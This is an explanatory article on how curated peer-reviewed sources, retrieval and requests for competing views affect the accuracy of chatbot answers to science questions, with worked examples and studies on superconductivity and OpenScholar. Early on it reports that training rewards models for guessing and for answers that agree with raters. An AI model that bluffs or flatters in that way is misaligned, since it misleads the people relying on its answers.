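# Peer-Reviewed Sources and Competing Views as Safeguards for AI Answers to Science Questions

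## The two safeguards and the errors they target

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them scientific questions, from whether a drug works to how fast the universe expands. The answers read well whether or not they are right. Two safeguards are meant to help. One is to make the model answer from a curated collection, a set of documents chosen in advance by hand or by stated rules. These are typically peer-reviewed papers, which other specialists vetted before publication. The other is to make the model present the competing views where researchers disagree.

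The same training produces both the fluency and the errors. A model trained to predict the next word learns whatever recurs, such as grammar, tone or the layout of a reference. It does much worse with a fact that occurs once, because it can't infer the fact from a pattern. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a simplified setting, a model that has had only next-word training states falsehoods at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, one should expect invented answers for at least 20% of birthdays, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Later training reduces the problem, but the usual tests reward guessing, because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or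 "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini despite an error rate above three quarters. GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer, made far fewer errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists a further cause, which is that the people who rate answers during training prefer the ones that agree with them.

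### Five errors

Wrong answers about science take several forms, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

- A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's own 2001 dissertation and got three different titles and three different dates, all wrong.
- A real source may not support the statement. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, show an AI search engine crediting the James Webb telescope with the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system. The NASA page it cited announced only that Webb had confirmed its first such planet.
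- An answer may report a bad or overturned study faithfully, for instance by summarising the 1998 *Lancet* paper that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism without adding that the journal retracted it in 2010.
- An answer may state a fair source too strongly. A trial found that weekly dulaglutide beat placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In a model's summary the drug became an effective and safe treatment option for them, an example from Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*.
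- An answer may present an open dispute as settled, for instance by giving the expansion rate of the universe as 73 kilometres per second per megaparsec and leaving out that measurements based on the early universe give about 67.

How much these errors matter depends on the question and on who asks it. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong load limit for an elevator. A question is high-stakes when a wrong answer can do serious harm and the person asking cannot easily check it. A cardiologist may notice that a chatbot has overstated a trial of a familiar drug, but a patient deciding whether to stop taking it probably will not. Liu and colleagues point out that, in the Webb example, people who ask about the telescope's latest discoveries tend to know little about them and so will struggle to pick out the unsupported sentence.

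A curated collection deals most directly with fabricated citations. If the program accepts only references to documents it holds, it can look up each one and reject any that are invented. Mismatches between a statement and its source also become easier to find because the passage is at hand, though somebody still has to compare the two. Protection against overturned studies depends on what the collection contains. If nobody has removed the retracted papers, the model can cite them accurately, and the safeguard may do harm. In ClashEval, an earlier test cited in *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), wrong retrieved text displaced a model's correct knowledge more than 60% of the time.

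Using peer-reviewed sources does little to prevent overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee gave models the full abstract or article, and DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 still broadened the conclusions in 26–73% of cases. Instructing models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly in breadth from the original abstracts. The models tested date from 2023 to March 2025, and the coding was strict, since a change of tense alone counted as broadening. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes the typical case, in which a treatment that "was effective in this study" becomes one that "is effective". Some readers would accept that change, but it might matter to a doctor choosing a treatment.

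Presenting competing views is meant to keep an AI from describing an open dispute as settled. It can also reveal that a study has been overturned, if the opposing view includes the refutation. It does not protect against fabricated citations, because a model can invent references for both sides.

### From question to cited answer

The usual way to have a model answer from a collection of documents is retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, in which a program searches the documents and the model then writes from the passages found. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes each stage of one such system for scientific papers.

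Before anyone asks a question, the program cuts the papers into passages. OpenScholar split 45 million papers into about 234 million passages, each a block of 250 words with the paper's title attached. A small neural network, called the encoder, then converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training adjusts the encoder so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions.

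The encoder also converts the question into a vector, and the program ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to the question's. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question vector *q* and a passage vector *p*, it is (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|), which equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything to a human reader, so this invented example uses three-number vectors. Suppose the question "Does vitamin D prevent colds?" has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the collection holds three passages.

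| Passage | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A. Vitamin D and colds: a trial finds no difference | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| B. Vitamin D and bone density in older women | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| C. Cholecalciferol and acute respiratory infection: a trial finds fewer infections | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products. For passage A, it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A program that keeps the two best matches gives the model passages A and B. It drops passage C, which is relevant but supports the opposite answer, because that passage uses "cholecalciferol" (the chemical name of vitamin D3) where the question uses "vitamin D". The model then writes its answer from a single relevant trial, and the reader doesn't learn about the disagreement.

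According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), vector search is meant to find documents related in meaning even when they share no terminology with the query, but science is a hard case because terms differ between fields and change over time. A good encoder may well place "cholecalciferol" close to "vitamin D", but tests suggest that wording can still affect the results. For *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built 250 pairs of passages that both contained the answer to a question. One passage spelled a name as the question did ("Seyhun") and the other did not ("Houshang Seyhoun"), and the encoders favoured the literal match. One encoder, Contriever, even tended to prefer passages without the answer. OpenScholar's encoder descends from Contriever, though its builders trained it further on scientific papers. In an example from *Beyond Single-Score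 Ranking* (2026), a model failed to match a paper on machine translation with one on speech recognition that used an equivalent method, because the two fields describe it in different words.

A paper can also be close in topic without being relevant. Yoo (2026), in *Topic Is Not Agenda*, grouped 3.58 million papers by their citation links and checked the ten nearest neighbours of each paper in a large sample. With four encoders, 45–52% of the neighbours belonged to the same sub-field, but only 15–21% to the same narrow line of research. The lower range is still hundreds of times better than chance, and a useful paper can belong to another citation group, so it overstates the failure somewhat. For disputed questions, a finding by Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, is perhaps more troubling. All eight encoders they tested scored passages naming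 the answer that the encoder already rated as likely above passages supporting a valid alternative. They tested simple facts, not research papers, but a search with this bias would tend to return the familiar view.

The next stage is re-ranking, in which a second model takes the question and one passage together and scores how well the passage answers the question. This is more accurate than comparing two vectors made separately, but too slow to run on millions of passages, so OpenScholar applies it only to the 100 nearest passages plus any added by keyword and web searches. OpenScholar also allows at most three passages per paper and gives some weight to citation counts, which presumably favours established work over a recent dissent. In the vitamin D example, a re-ranker would give passage B a low score because it doesn't answer the question, but it could not recover passage C, which it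 never received.

The language model then receives the question with the best passages and writes an answer, with markers linking its statements to particular passages. As a final check in OpenScholar, the same model looks for statements that need a source but lack one, and adds a citation. The weakness of this check is that it may add a citation to a sentence that came from the model's training. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* distinguishes this danger, a summary that reflects the model's training instead of the retrieved papers, from invented and misattributed studies.

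### Scoring the citations

An evaluator can compare the statements in an answer with its sources. Suppose the vitamin D answer makes four statements and lists passages A and B.

| Statement | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A trial found no fewer colds with vitamin D | cited, backs it | – |
| 2. Vitamin D raised bone density in older women | – | cited, backs it |
| 3. The colds trial ran for two winters | backs it, but not cited | – |
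| 4. Vitamin D strengthens the immune system | – | cited, does not back it |

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Two of the answer's three citations do, so its precision is 67%. Citation recall is the share of supportable statements that have a citation supporting them. Statements 1 and 2 do, out of four, so recall is 50%. Statement 3 lowers recall even though source A would have supported it. Only statement 4 is strictly unsupported, since none of the answer's sources supports it.

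Liu and colleagues defined citation recall and precision for AI search engines, and wanted both because either one alone is easy to inflate. Citing every page on the web after every sentence would give an answer high recall but very low precision, while including only one safe citation would give it perfect precision. The four engines they audited in early 2023 averaged 51.5% recall and 74.5% precision, though these figures are now dated.

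Definitions vary a little between studies. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, give half credit for partial support. An answer with one partly supported sentence, one fully supported sentence and one uncited sentence then scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 on precision and (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5 on recall. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report "citation thoroughness", the share of all possible correct citations that an answer makes, which is easy to confuse with recall. If ten listed sources support a statement and the answer cites one of them, the statement counts fully towards recall but scores only a tenth on thoroughness.

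These numbers don't depend on whether the source is right. An accurate summary of the retracted vaccine paper, with a citation after every sentence, scores 100% on precision and recall, and so does an answer that leaves out every dissenting study.

### Model graders

Filling in such tables by hand is slow. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 judgments of whether a source backed a statement, so they used a model grader, a language model that scores the answers of other models. If a grader is lenient or has odd preferences, the fault affects every score, so researchers compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones. People judged 100 items of the same kind, and the correlation between their verdicts and the grader's was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call that moderate and list the reliance on a grader as a limitation of their method.

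In a larger comparison, Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o and human judges label 6,742 pairs of a sentence and the passage it cited as full, partial or no support. The two chose the same label 56% of the time. People found no support in 35% of the pairs and GPT-4o in 18%. On another set of topics, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before deciding, and agreement rose to 72%, though some of that agreement may be deference. The human labels were not fully reliable either. When another person re-judged 537 pairs, that person agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the original human judges (kappa 0.07). Both values are low, since a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

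It is therefore sensible to compare a grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts relabelled a sample without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the grader's agreement with them fell within the range of their agreement with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a grader comparing research reports matched individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts matched each other 58% of the time, though this was based on only 50 human judgments. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found the opposite. When asked which research questions were less obvious, two experts agreed with each other 60% of the time and two model graders agreed with each other 52% of the time, but agreement between experts and graders fell as low as 22%,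 because the graders shared preferences that the experts did not. Judging whether a passage supports a sentence is a much narrower task than judging whether an idea is obvious, so a grader that does well on one needs to be checked again before it is trusted on the other.

### Ways to obtain competing views

The simplest way to get competing views is for the user to ask for them. But the user has to know that a dispute exists, and a leading question makes a balanced answer less likely. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put opposite framings of the same debate to GPT-5's deep research mode, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. Each answer supported the side that its question favored.

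Developers can instead give the system a standing instruction to present the main positions on any contested question. This protects users who would not think to ask for them, but a token sentence may satisfy the instruction. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues count an answer to a debate question as one-sided only if it lacks points for one of the sides, so a single line of dissent in a long report is enough to pass. The instruction can also lead to false balance when the evidence has largely decided a question, because the system may present two positions as equally well supported when they are not.

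*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends a third approach, which is to have the system look for evidence against its current interpretation and search again using terms from the first papers it finds. In the vitamin D example, a second search for respiratory infections might have found passage C. Telling the model to be balanced could not have done this, because the model can only guess at a study that the search has not returned.

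In AI debate, two AI advisers defend opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or another model. Each adviser has a reason to find flaws in the other's case, such as a cited source that does not support a claim. The judge still has to assess the evidence separately from the quality of the writing.

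## Superconductivity: six systems graded by physicists

High-temperature superconductivity is a good subject for testing both safeguards because physicists have published thousands of papers on it and still disagree about its cause. In *Expert evaluation of LLM world models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues had specialists write questions about the field and grade the answers of six AI systems. Four of the systems searched the web, and two drew only on a curated collection. The researchers conclude that the two curated systems outperformed the others, but their detailed results support this for only one of the two, NotebookLM, which also had detailed instructions to present competing views.

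### Why physicists disagree

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance below a certain temperature. In conventional superconductors such as lead, vibrations of the crystal hold electrons together in pairs. In 1986, physicists discovered that some cuprates, which are ceramics made of copper, oxygen and other elements, superconduct at much higher temperatures. *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), Google's own account of the study, gives the highest known threshold as roughly −140 °C. The conventional theory cannot explain a threshold that high, so something other than crystal vibrations probably pairs the electrons in cuprates, and physicists do not agree on what.

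Part of the difficulty is that a cuprate's properties depend on its doping, the number of mobile charges that chemists add or remove by altering its composition. At low doping it is a magnetic insulator, at intermediate doping a superconductor, and at high doping closer to an ordinary metal. Results also vary between compounds and between samples, and physicists have more than a dozen kinds of measurement, each of which captures a different aspect of the electrons' behaviour. A theory that fits one set of measurements tends to fit another poorly.

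In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini read the abstracts of about 18,000 highly cited papers on superconductors of all kinds and score each paper's support for nine candidate mechanisms. These include crystal vibrations, which are the older explanation, as well as fluctuations in the material's magnetism, ripples in the density of its electrons and the repulsion between electrons. The 5,446 papers that supported any mechanism gave some support to an average of 1.79 mechanisms each. The most common measurements, such as electrical resistance, are compatible with several mechanisms, and techniques that distinguish better between them are rarer. Cheng and colleagues remark that full agreement is hard to reach even among themselves.

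### The collection, the questions and the grading

Twelve specialists recommended 15 review articles, papers that survey other people's work. Guo and colleagues gathered everything the reviews cited. The newest review dated from 2020, so they added 28 more recent experimental papers, for a total of 3,279. They wanted answers grounded in measurements, so they had a language model sort the papers by title and abstract into experimental and theoretical. The 1,726 experimental papers became the curated collection.

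Only 765 of the papers in the collection were free to read online, and publishers supplied the other 961. A paper could qualify just by being cited in a review. Reviews cite mistaken early work along with the work that corrected it, so the collection contained claims that physicists no longer accept.

The specialists then wrote 67 questions. Some have an agreed answer, such as the doping at which LSCO, a lanthanum-based cuprate, goes through a Lifshitz transition (a change in the pattern of its electrons' momenta). Others require results from many kinds of experiment or concern matters on which physicists disagree. In the examples Guo and colleagues print, the prompt also includes instructions to rely on experimental references, provide links and answer concisely.

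The four web systems were ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced (Gemini 1.5 Pro). The fifth was NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions from documents the user uploads. The sixth was a custom retrieval system in which Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote an answer from the retrieved passages and a second search added the five best-matching figures. Guo and colleagues collected all the answers in early December 2024.

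Nine specialists graded the text of the answers without knowing which system had written each one. They scored each answer 2 (good), 1 (acceptable) or 0 (bad) on four criteria. A balanced answer alerts the reader to different views where physicists disagree. A comprehensive answer includes all known experimental facts. A succinct answer is brief and does not repeat itself. An answer supported by evidence rests on trustworthy experiments and cites them fully. Two specialists also graded the relevance of images from Perplexity and the custom system, the only systems that consistently supplied them.

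Each specialist graded only some of the questions. Guo and colleagues kept a grade only if the same person had graded all six systems on that question and criterion, which stops a harsh grader from hurting one system more than another. They don't report how well the graders agreed, so it's hard to know how much a different panel would have changed the scores.

The blinding matters because Google makes NotebookLM, Gemini and the model inside the custom system, and many of the study's authors work there. It may have been incomplete, because both NotebookLM answers in the supporting information open with a line about summarising perspectives from the provided sources, which a grader could learn to recognise. The panel also had ties to the source material, since some of the study's authors had written or co-written at least four of the 15 reviews. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field where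 few people can judge the answers, but they mean that a high grade partly reflects what this group considers important.

### The grades

NotebookLM had the highest mean scores for balance, comprehensiveness and evidence. Venugopalan and Kim report that the custom system and the web system Gemini were also in the top three for both balance and comprehensiveness. Guo and colleagues describe NotebookLM as marginally better than the web systems on succinctness, but Venugopalan and Kim call it the least succinct of the six.

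Guo and colleagues chart the mean scores and, in the supporting information, test the differences between systems. The table gives the p-values for the three criteria that concern content. A p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equally good. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

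| Web system | NotebookLM: balance | NotebookLM: comprehensive | NotebookLM: evidence | Custom: balance | Custom: comprehensive | Custom: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.011 | 0.067 | 0.61 | 0.017 |
| Perplexity | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.036 | 0.014 | 0.62 | 0.005 |
| Claude | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| Gemini | <0.001 | 0.033 | 0.012 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.030 |

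NotebookLM beat every web system on all three criteria. The custom system had the same papers, but it was indistinguishable from all four web systems for comprehensiveness, and for balance it beat only Perplexity and Claude.

On evidence, the custom system differed significantly from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Claude, but it almost certainly scored below the first three. A p-value doesn't show which system scored higher, but the order can be inferred here because NotebookLM came first. If the custom system had scored above ChatGPT, it would have been closer to NotebookLM, and its p-value against NotebookLM would have been larger than ChatGPT's. Instead it was much smaller, at about 0.0000002 compared with about 0.01. The same reasoning puts the custom system below Perplexity and Gemini and above Claude.

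Of the custom system's twelve comparisons with web systems, three went in its favour, three went against it and six were inconclusive. These results fall well short of supporting the general claim that systems with curated literature do better. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap between the custom system and NotebookLM to the custom system's simple text search. Its answers may also have cited too little for a rubric that rewarded full citation. The one answer from it that they print in full lists four papers, while NotebookLM's answer to the same question has twelve references.

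### Curated papers or a request for balance?

Along with the papers, Guo and colleagues gave NotebookLM instructions to write a "summary of major different perspectives or points of view", with numerical results as examples for each, and then to tie the findings back to the question. These instructions cover much of what the criterion of balance rewards. The custom system had a briefer instruction, in a prompt that described it as an expert chatbot that "provides different points of view". Guo and colleagues describe no such instruction for the web systems.

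| | Instructed to give different views | Not instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Curated collection | NotebookLM, custom system | none |
| Open web | none | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude, Gemini |

The experiment tested only two of the four combinations of papers and instruction, so it cannot separate their effects. Gemini might have given equally balanced answers with NotebookLM's instruction, or NotebookLM might have given a single confident view without it. Later experiments on debated questions measured the effect of such an instruction alone.

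The custom system had both the collection and a request for different views, but it did not clearly score higher than ChatGPT or Gemini for balance. These two features together are therefore not enough to explain NotebookLM's lead. NotebookLM also had a much more specific instruction, probably a better search, and a table of material names and technical terms that Guo and colleagues put in its prompt. The specific instruction seems the most likely explanation for its lead in balance.

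The choice of sources is a more natural explanation for the results on evidence. The web systems often cited popular articles and unreviewed preprints, and sometimes repeated a theorist's speculation without a caveat. A collection of published experiments largely rules this out. But access may matter as much as vetting. More than half of the collection came from publishers, and a web system that could not get past a paywall would have had to rely on the abstract or a lower-quality free source. To test vetting alone, one would have to give the web systems the same 961 papers and let them keep searching the rest of the web.

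The instruction also had a drawback. The specialists found NotebookLM's presentation of rival views occasionally excessive, though they thought it could help alert students and other non-experts to how unsettled the field is. Readers who already know about the disputes have less use for a list of them and may want to know which views the evidence favours.

### Ten expected lines of evidence

One of the 67 questions was about the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point. This is a transition between two states of matter at absolute zero, which physicists reach by changing something other than temperature, in this case the doping. On one view, such a point is hidden beneath the superconducting state, and the fluctuations around it explain both cuprates' odd behaviour as metals and their superconductivity.

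The specialists expected a comprehensive answer to cover ten lines of evidence. The table compares this list with the full answers from NotebookLM and the custom system, which appear in the supporting information.

| Expected evidence | In the two answers |
|---|---|
| The electrons' specific heat peaks at low temperature | Both |
| Resistance rises in a straight line with temperature, even when very cold | Both |
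| The Hall number, a measure of how many charges can move, peaks near absolute zero | Only a general change in the Hall signal |
| The number of mobile charges goes from x to 1 + x, where x is the doping | Only a general change in the Hall signal |
| Disconnected arcs in the map of electron momenta join into a full surface | Only a change inferred from the Hall signal |
| The electrons' effective mass grows without limit (from quantum oscillations) | Neither |
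| The material's responses depend on the ratio of frequency to temperature | Neither |
| X-ray diffraction shows how far ordered patterns extend | Neither |
| Ultrasound measurements show kinks | Neither |
| A temperature difference produces a large voltage at low temperature | Neither |

NotebookLM's answer is a respectable account of the debate. It describes three positions. The first is that a critical point at a doping of about 0.19 drives both the strange metal and the superconductivity. The second is that two phenomena physicists often link end at different dopings, 0.16 and 0.19, which suggests at least two critical points. The third is that the cause is a hidden form of order that nobody has identified. It describes the role of the critical point as unresolved. But the question asked for evidence and a concise answer, and most of the text covers the three positions. The test was a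 little unfair here, because ten lines of evidence do not fit easily into a concise answer.

More seriously, the systems missed key papers on quantum criticality that were in the collection but never use the phrase "quantum critical point". A specialist can recognize relevant measurements whatever they are called, but a search for similar text can miss them, as in the vitamin D example.

Iorsh, Kapitonov and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain-Aware Pipeline for Structured Extraction and Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, isolated the effect of the search method by asking 100 questions about superconductivity papers with the language model and prompt fixed. Keyword search put the right paper among the top five results for 67% of the questions about a named material's critical temperature, where the chemical formula is an excellent search term. For the five open questions about evidence,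 keyword search found none of the right papers and vector search found 40%. Five questions are too few for a firm figure, but the direction of the difference fits what the cuprate specialists saw.

The best search method found the right paper for 47% of all questions, but no method retrieved the passage with the answer for more than 23%. When asked about the compound NbB₂, for example, the model answered that it superconducts below 39 kelvin, but the correct value is 9.5. The search had ranked the correct paper second, but the model received a fragment containing the number 39 instead of the passage it needed. With one search method, the model gave 16 answers, and only four were right, although the retrieved text supported all of them. Iorsh and colleagues used a small model that declined to answer most questions. A stronger model might have detected some of the mismatches, but the search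 figures do not depend on which model writes the answer.

### Errors that curation left in place

The specialists praised NotebookLM's answer about the pairing symmetry of cuprates for its nuance, but they also marked errors in it. Pairing can be equally strong in every direction (s-wave), or it can vary with direction and vanish along some lines, as in d-wave. The answer correctly identified d-wave as the symmetry favoured by most of the evidence, and so avoided false balance on the main point. It then listed s-wave as a proposal for one group, the electron-doped cuprates, and mentioned other evidence for d-wave in some of them.

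The s-wave claim rested on early measurements, and later papers in the collection had overturned it. NotebookLM presented the old and new views as a current disagreement. An instruction to list perspectives may even encourage this error, because an abandoned view looks like another perspective unless the system takes dates into account. Curating the collection did not prevent this, since the early papers were genuine, peer-reviewed and well cited. Unlike a retracted paper, which carries a formal notice, a superseded paper contains nothing to warn the reader.

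According to the same answer, neutron scattering showed that pairing in one compound is equal in all directions. Neutron scattering does not measure pairing symmetry, and none of the references mentions it, so this statement was unsupported. Two of the references had nothing to do with cuprates. A reader could catch both errors by comparing each sentence with its source, but only someone who knows the field would catch the outdated claim.

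The specialists also wanted the systems to read figures, because in an experimental field the data are in the plots and the text gives the authors' interpretation of them. One question was about the size of vortices, the small whirlpools of current that form in these materials in a magnetic field. The specialists had in mind a well-known image in which the vortices are bright patches, each about 100 ångströms (ten billionths of a metre) across by the scale bar. Neither of the two systems that supplied images returned it. The custom system matched figures mostly by their captions and could not take a measurement from a plot. Its images were still significantly more relevant than Perplexity's, which included artistic renderings from presentations on the web.

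The systems did well on simple factual questions. All six gave a satisfactory number for the Lifshitz transition in LSCO, and the two curated systems put it in better context. The specialists were surprised by how competent many answers were. They generally complained that the systems could not distinguish central theories from peripheral ones, and wrote with an authority that could mislead a non-expert about how much physicists know.

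### Newer models

The systems in the study are now two years old, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is out of date. Some panel members noticed that newer versions wrote better text while the authors were drafting the paper. Several had also found that follow-up questions improved the answers, but the study graded only first replies. Nobody appears to have repeated the expert grading with current systems, which would again take many hours from a few busy experts.

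Venugopalan and Kim point to a successor, *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025), but its 50 theoretical problems have exact answers, so it tests whether a model can do physics rather than whether it can weigh a body of literature. GPT-5 solved 30% of them in 2025, a score that also predates the current models.

Cheng and colleagues come closer to the original question. When they rescored a sample of 50 abstracts with other models, including GPT-5.4, the overall pattern of support for the nine mechanisms held, though changing the model altered the scores more than rewording the prompt did. This shows that recent models read the field fairly consistently. But the method does not fully separate a paper's findings from its authors' interpretations, or citations that endorse a paper from those that criticise it. An assistant would need to make both distinctions to recognise an overturned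 claim.

The most direct later evidence is on reading figures. Surge AI's Chartography, reported on the leaderboard page for the company's *DAYJOB*, tests models on professional charts such as contour maps and survival curves. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra score about 71% on it. This is far beyond matching captions, but a physicist would not rely on an assistant that misread more than a quarter of the plots.

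Raw data are harder for models to interpret. *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated results from two techniques important in this field, presented as tables of numbers with realistic noise. A perfect answer scored 1, and an answer off by a typical experimental error scored 0.5. The best average was 0.34 when models read the numbers directly and 0.46 when they could write and run code. The second score was about the same as the 0.45 from programs that a graduate student had written over three days. With little noise, the best model reached 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the student's programs.

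## OpenScholar: answers from 45 million papers

OpenScholar draws on 45 million papers from across the sciences, compared with the superconductivity study's 1,726 papers on a single subject. The main requirement for including a paper is that it is free to read. Asai and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), described the system in a preprint in November 2024, and *Nature* published the work in February 2026. In their tests, its smaller version invented no citations, and experts often preferred its answers to those written by other experts. It is harder to tell whether the answers were correct, because the main test of correctness covered only 100 questions, all in computer science.

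### One question, step by step

One question in the preprint is about recent advances in using photonic crystals to enhance fluorescence for biosensing. Many biosensors detect a molecule by the glow of a fluorescent dye. Photonic crystals, which have a fine repeating structure that controls light, can make that glow brighter.

OpenScholar starts with three searches. Its encoder compares the question with about 236 million stored vectors and returns the 100 nearest passages. A language model also turns the question into keywords, and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, returns the most cited matches for each keyword. Finally, a web search limited to academic sites such as PubMed and arXiv adds at most ten results. Together the searches yield at least a hundred passages and sometimes a thousand.

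The re-ranker then selects the ten best passages for the language model. To train the re-ranker, Asai and colleagues had another language model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, write questions from paper abstracts and grade the passages that a search returned for them. The re-ranker learned its standard of relevance from these grades rather than from scientists. Passages graded 4 or 5 served as examples of good matches, and those graded 1 or 2 as examples of bad ones.

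The model then writes a draft with citations and criticises it in up to three comments. If a comment includes a new search query, the program runs it and adds the passages it finds. The model addresses the comments one at a time, each time revising the latest version of the draft. One comment on the photonics draft was to add more findings on surface effects, and it included a new query. The final answer named a surface effect as a key development. A final citation check adds missing citations but does not delete sentences, so a claim that no passage supports can remain in the answer.

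Different language models can do the writing. Asai and colleagues tried GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, and a much smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which they trained for the task and call OpenScholar-8B. They used the pipeline itself to make the training examples. A larger Llama model wrote questions based on 10,000 papers, answered them through the loop of criticism and revision, and graded the results, and the researchers kept only answers with high grades. In about 20% of cases, the larger model rated the first draft above the revised answer because the revisions had over-edited the text or made it repetitive.

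### The test questions and the scoring

To test the system, Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench, a set of 2,967 questions from doctoral students and researchers with doctorates. Answering a question generally requires several papers.

| Field | Questions | What the experts supplied | What the test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 100 | A list of items that a good answer should contain | Correctness, citations |
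| Biomedicine | 1,451 | Questions only | Citations |
| Neuroscience | 1,308 | Questions only | Citations |
| Computer science, physics and biomedicine | 108 | A full written answer | Citations, quality of writing, experts' preferences |

The researchers also count 208 long answers in the set, which matches the 108 written answers plus the 100 lists. For the other 93% of the questions, there is nothing to compare an answer with, so the test can show whether the citations support an answer's sentences but not whether the answer is right or complete. Three older collections of questions about single papers supplement the set.

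On the computer science questions, a model grader gives each answer a correctness score out of 100. Sixty of the points depend on the experts' list, where a must-have item counts twice as much as an optional one. One question asks which public datasets people use to evaluate type inference in Python (working out what kind of data each variable in a program holds). Its list has four must-have items and one optional item. The datasets are one must-have, and the other three are the goal of type inference, its importance for Python and the need for a common evaluation method. The weights add up to 4 × 2 + 1 = 9, so a perfect list of datasets earns 2/9 of the 60 points, or about 13. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the experts often asked for background that the question did not strictly require, and that language models are good at supplying it.

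The remaining 40 points are for length, expertise, citations and excerpts from sources. A model that answers from memory loses some of these points however accurate it is, so the "correctness" score measures more than correctness. The lists also partly reflect the taste of the experts who write them. When two experts wrote separate lists for the same ten questions, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.79, or 0.60 without the 40 general points.

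For citations, a second, smaller grader checks whether each cited passage supports its sentence. The score, F1, combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. The experts' own answers had a precision of 44.4% and a recall of 41.5%, for an F1 of about 43. That seems low for people who spent nearly an hour on each answer. The scoring is probably too strict, because it treats every sentence separately even though a citation in one sentence often covers the next.

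### Scores and experts' preferences

Asai and colleagues compared OpenScholar with models working from memory, with the same models given passages from the store but none of the further steps, and with two other products, Perplexity Pro and PaperQA2. Perplexity Pro is a commercial search assistant. PaperQA2 was built to answer questions from scientific papers and can also look for contradictions between them. It used GPT-4o to rank, summarise and write. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* describes how PaperQA2's predecessor, PaperQA, searches for papers, gathers evidence from them, searches again if the evidence is insufficient, and then answers.

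| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B from memory | 41.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved passages | 46.7 | 26.1 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 |
| Perplexity Pro | 40.0 | not measured |

The scores are for the 100 computer science questions. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), uses them when it puts OpenScholar 6.1% above GPT-4o and 5.5% above PaperQA2. Both figures are differences in points for the 8-billion-parameter version. The reported 12% gain from putting the pipeline around GPT-4o is also a difference in points (12.7).

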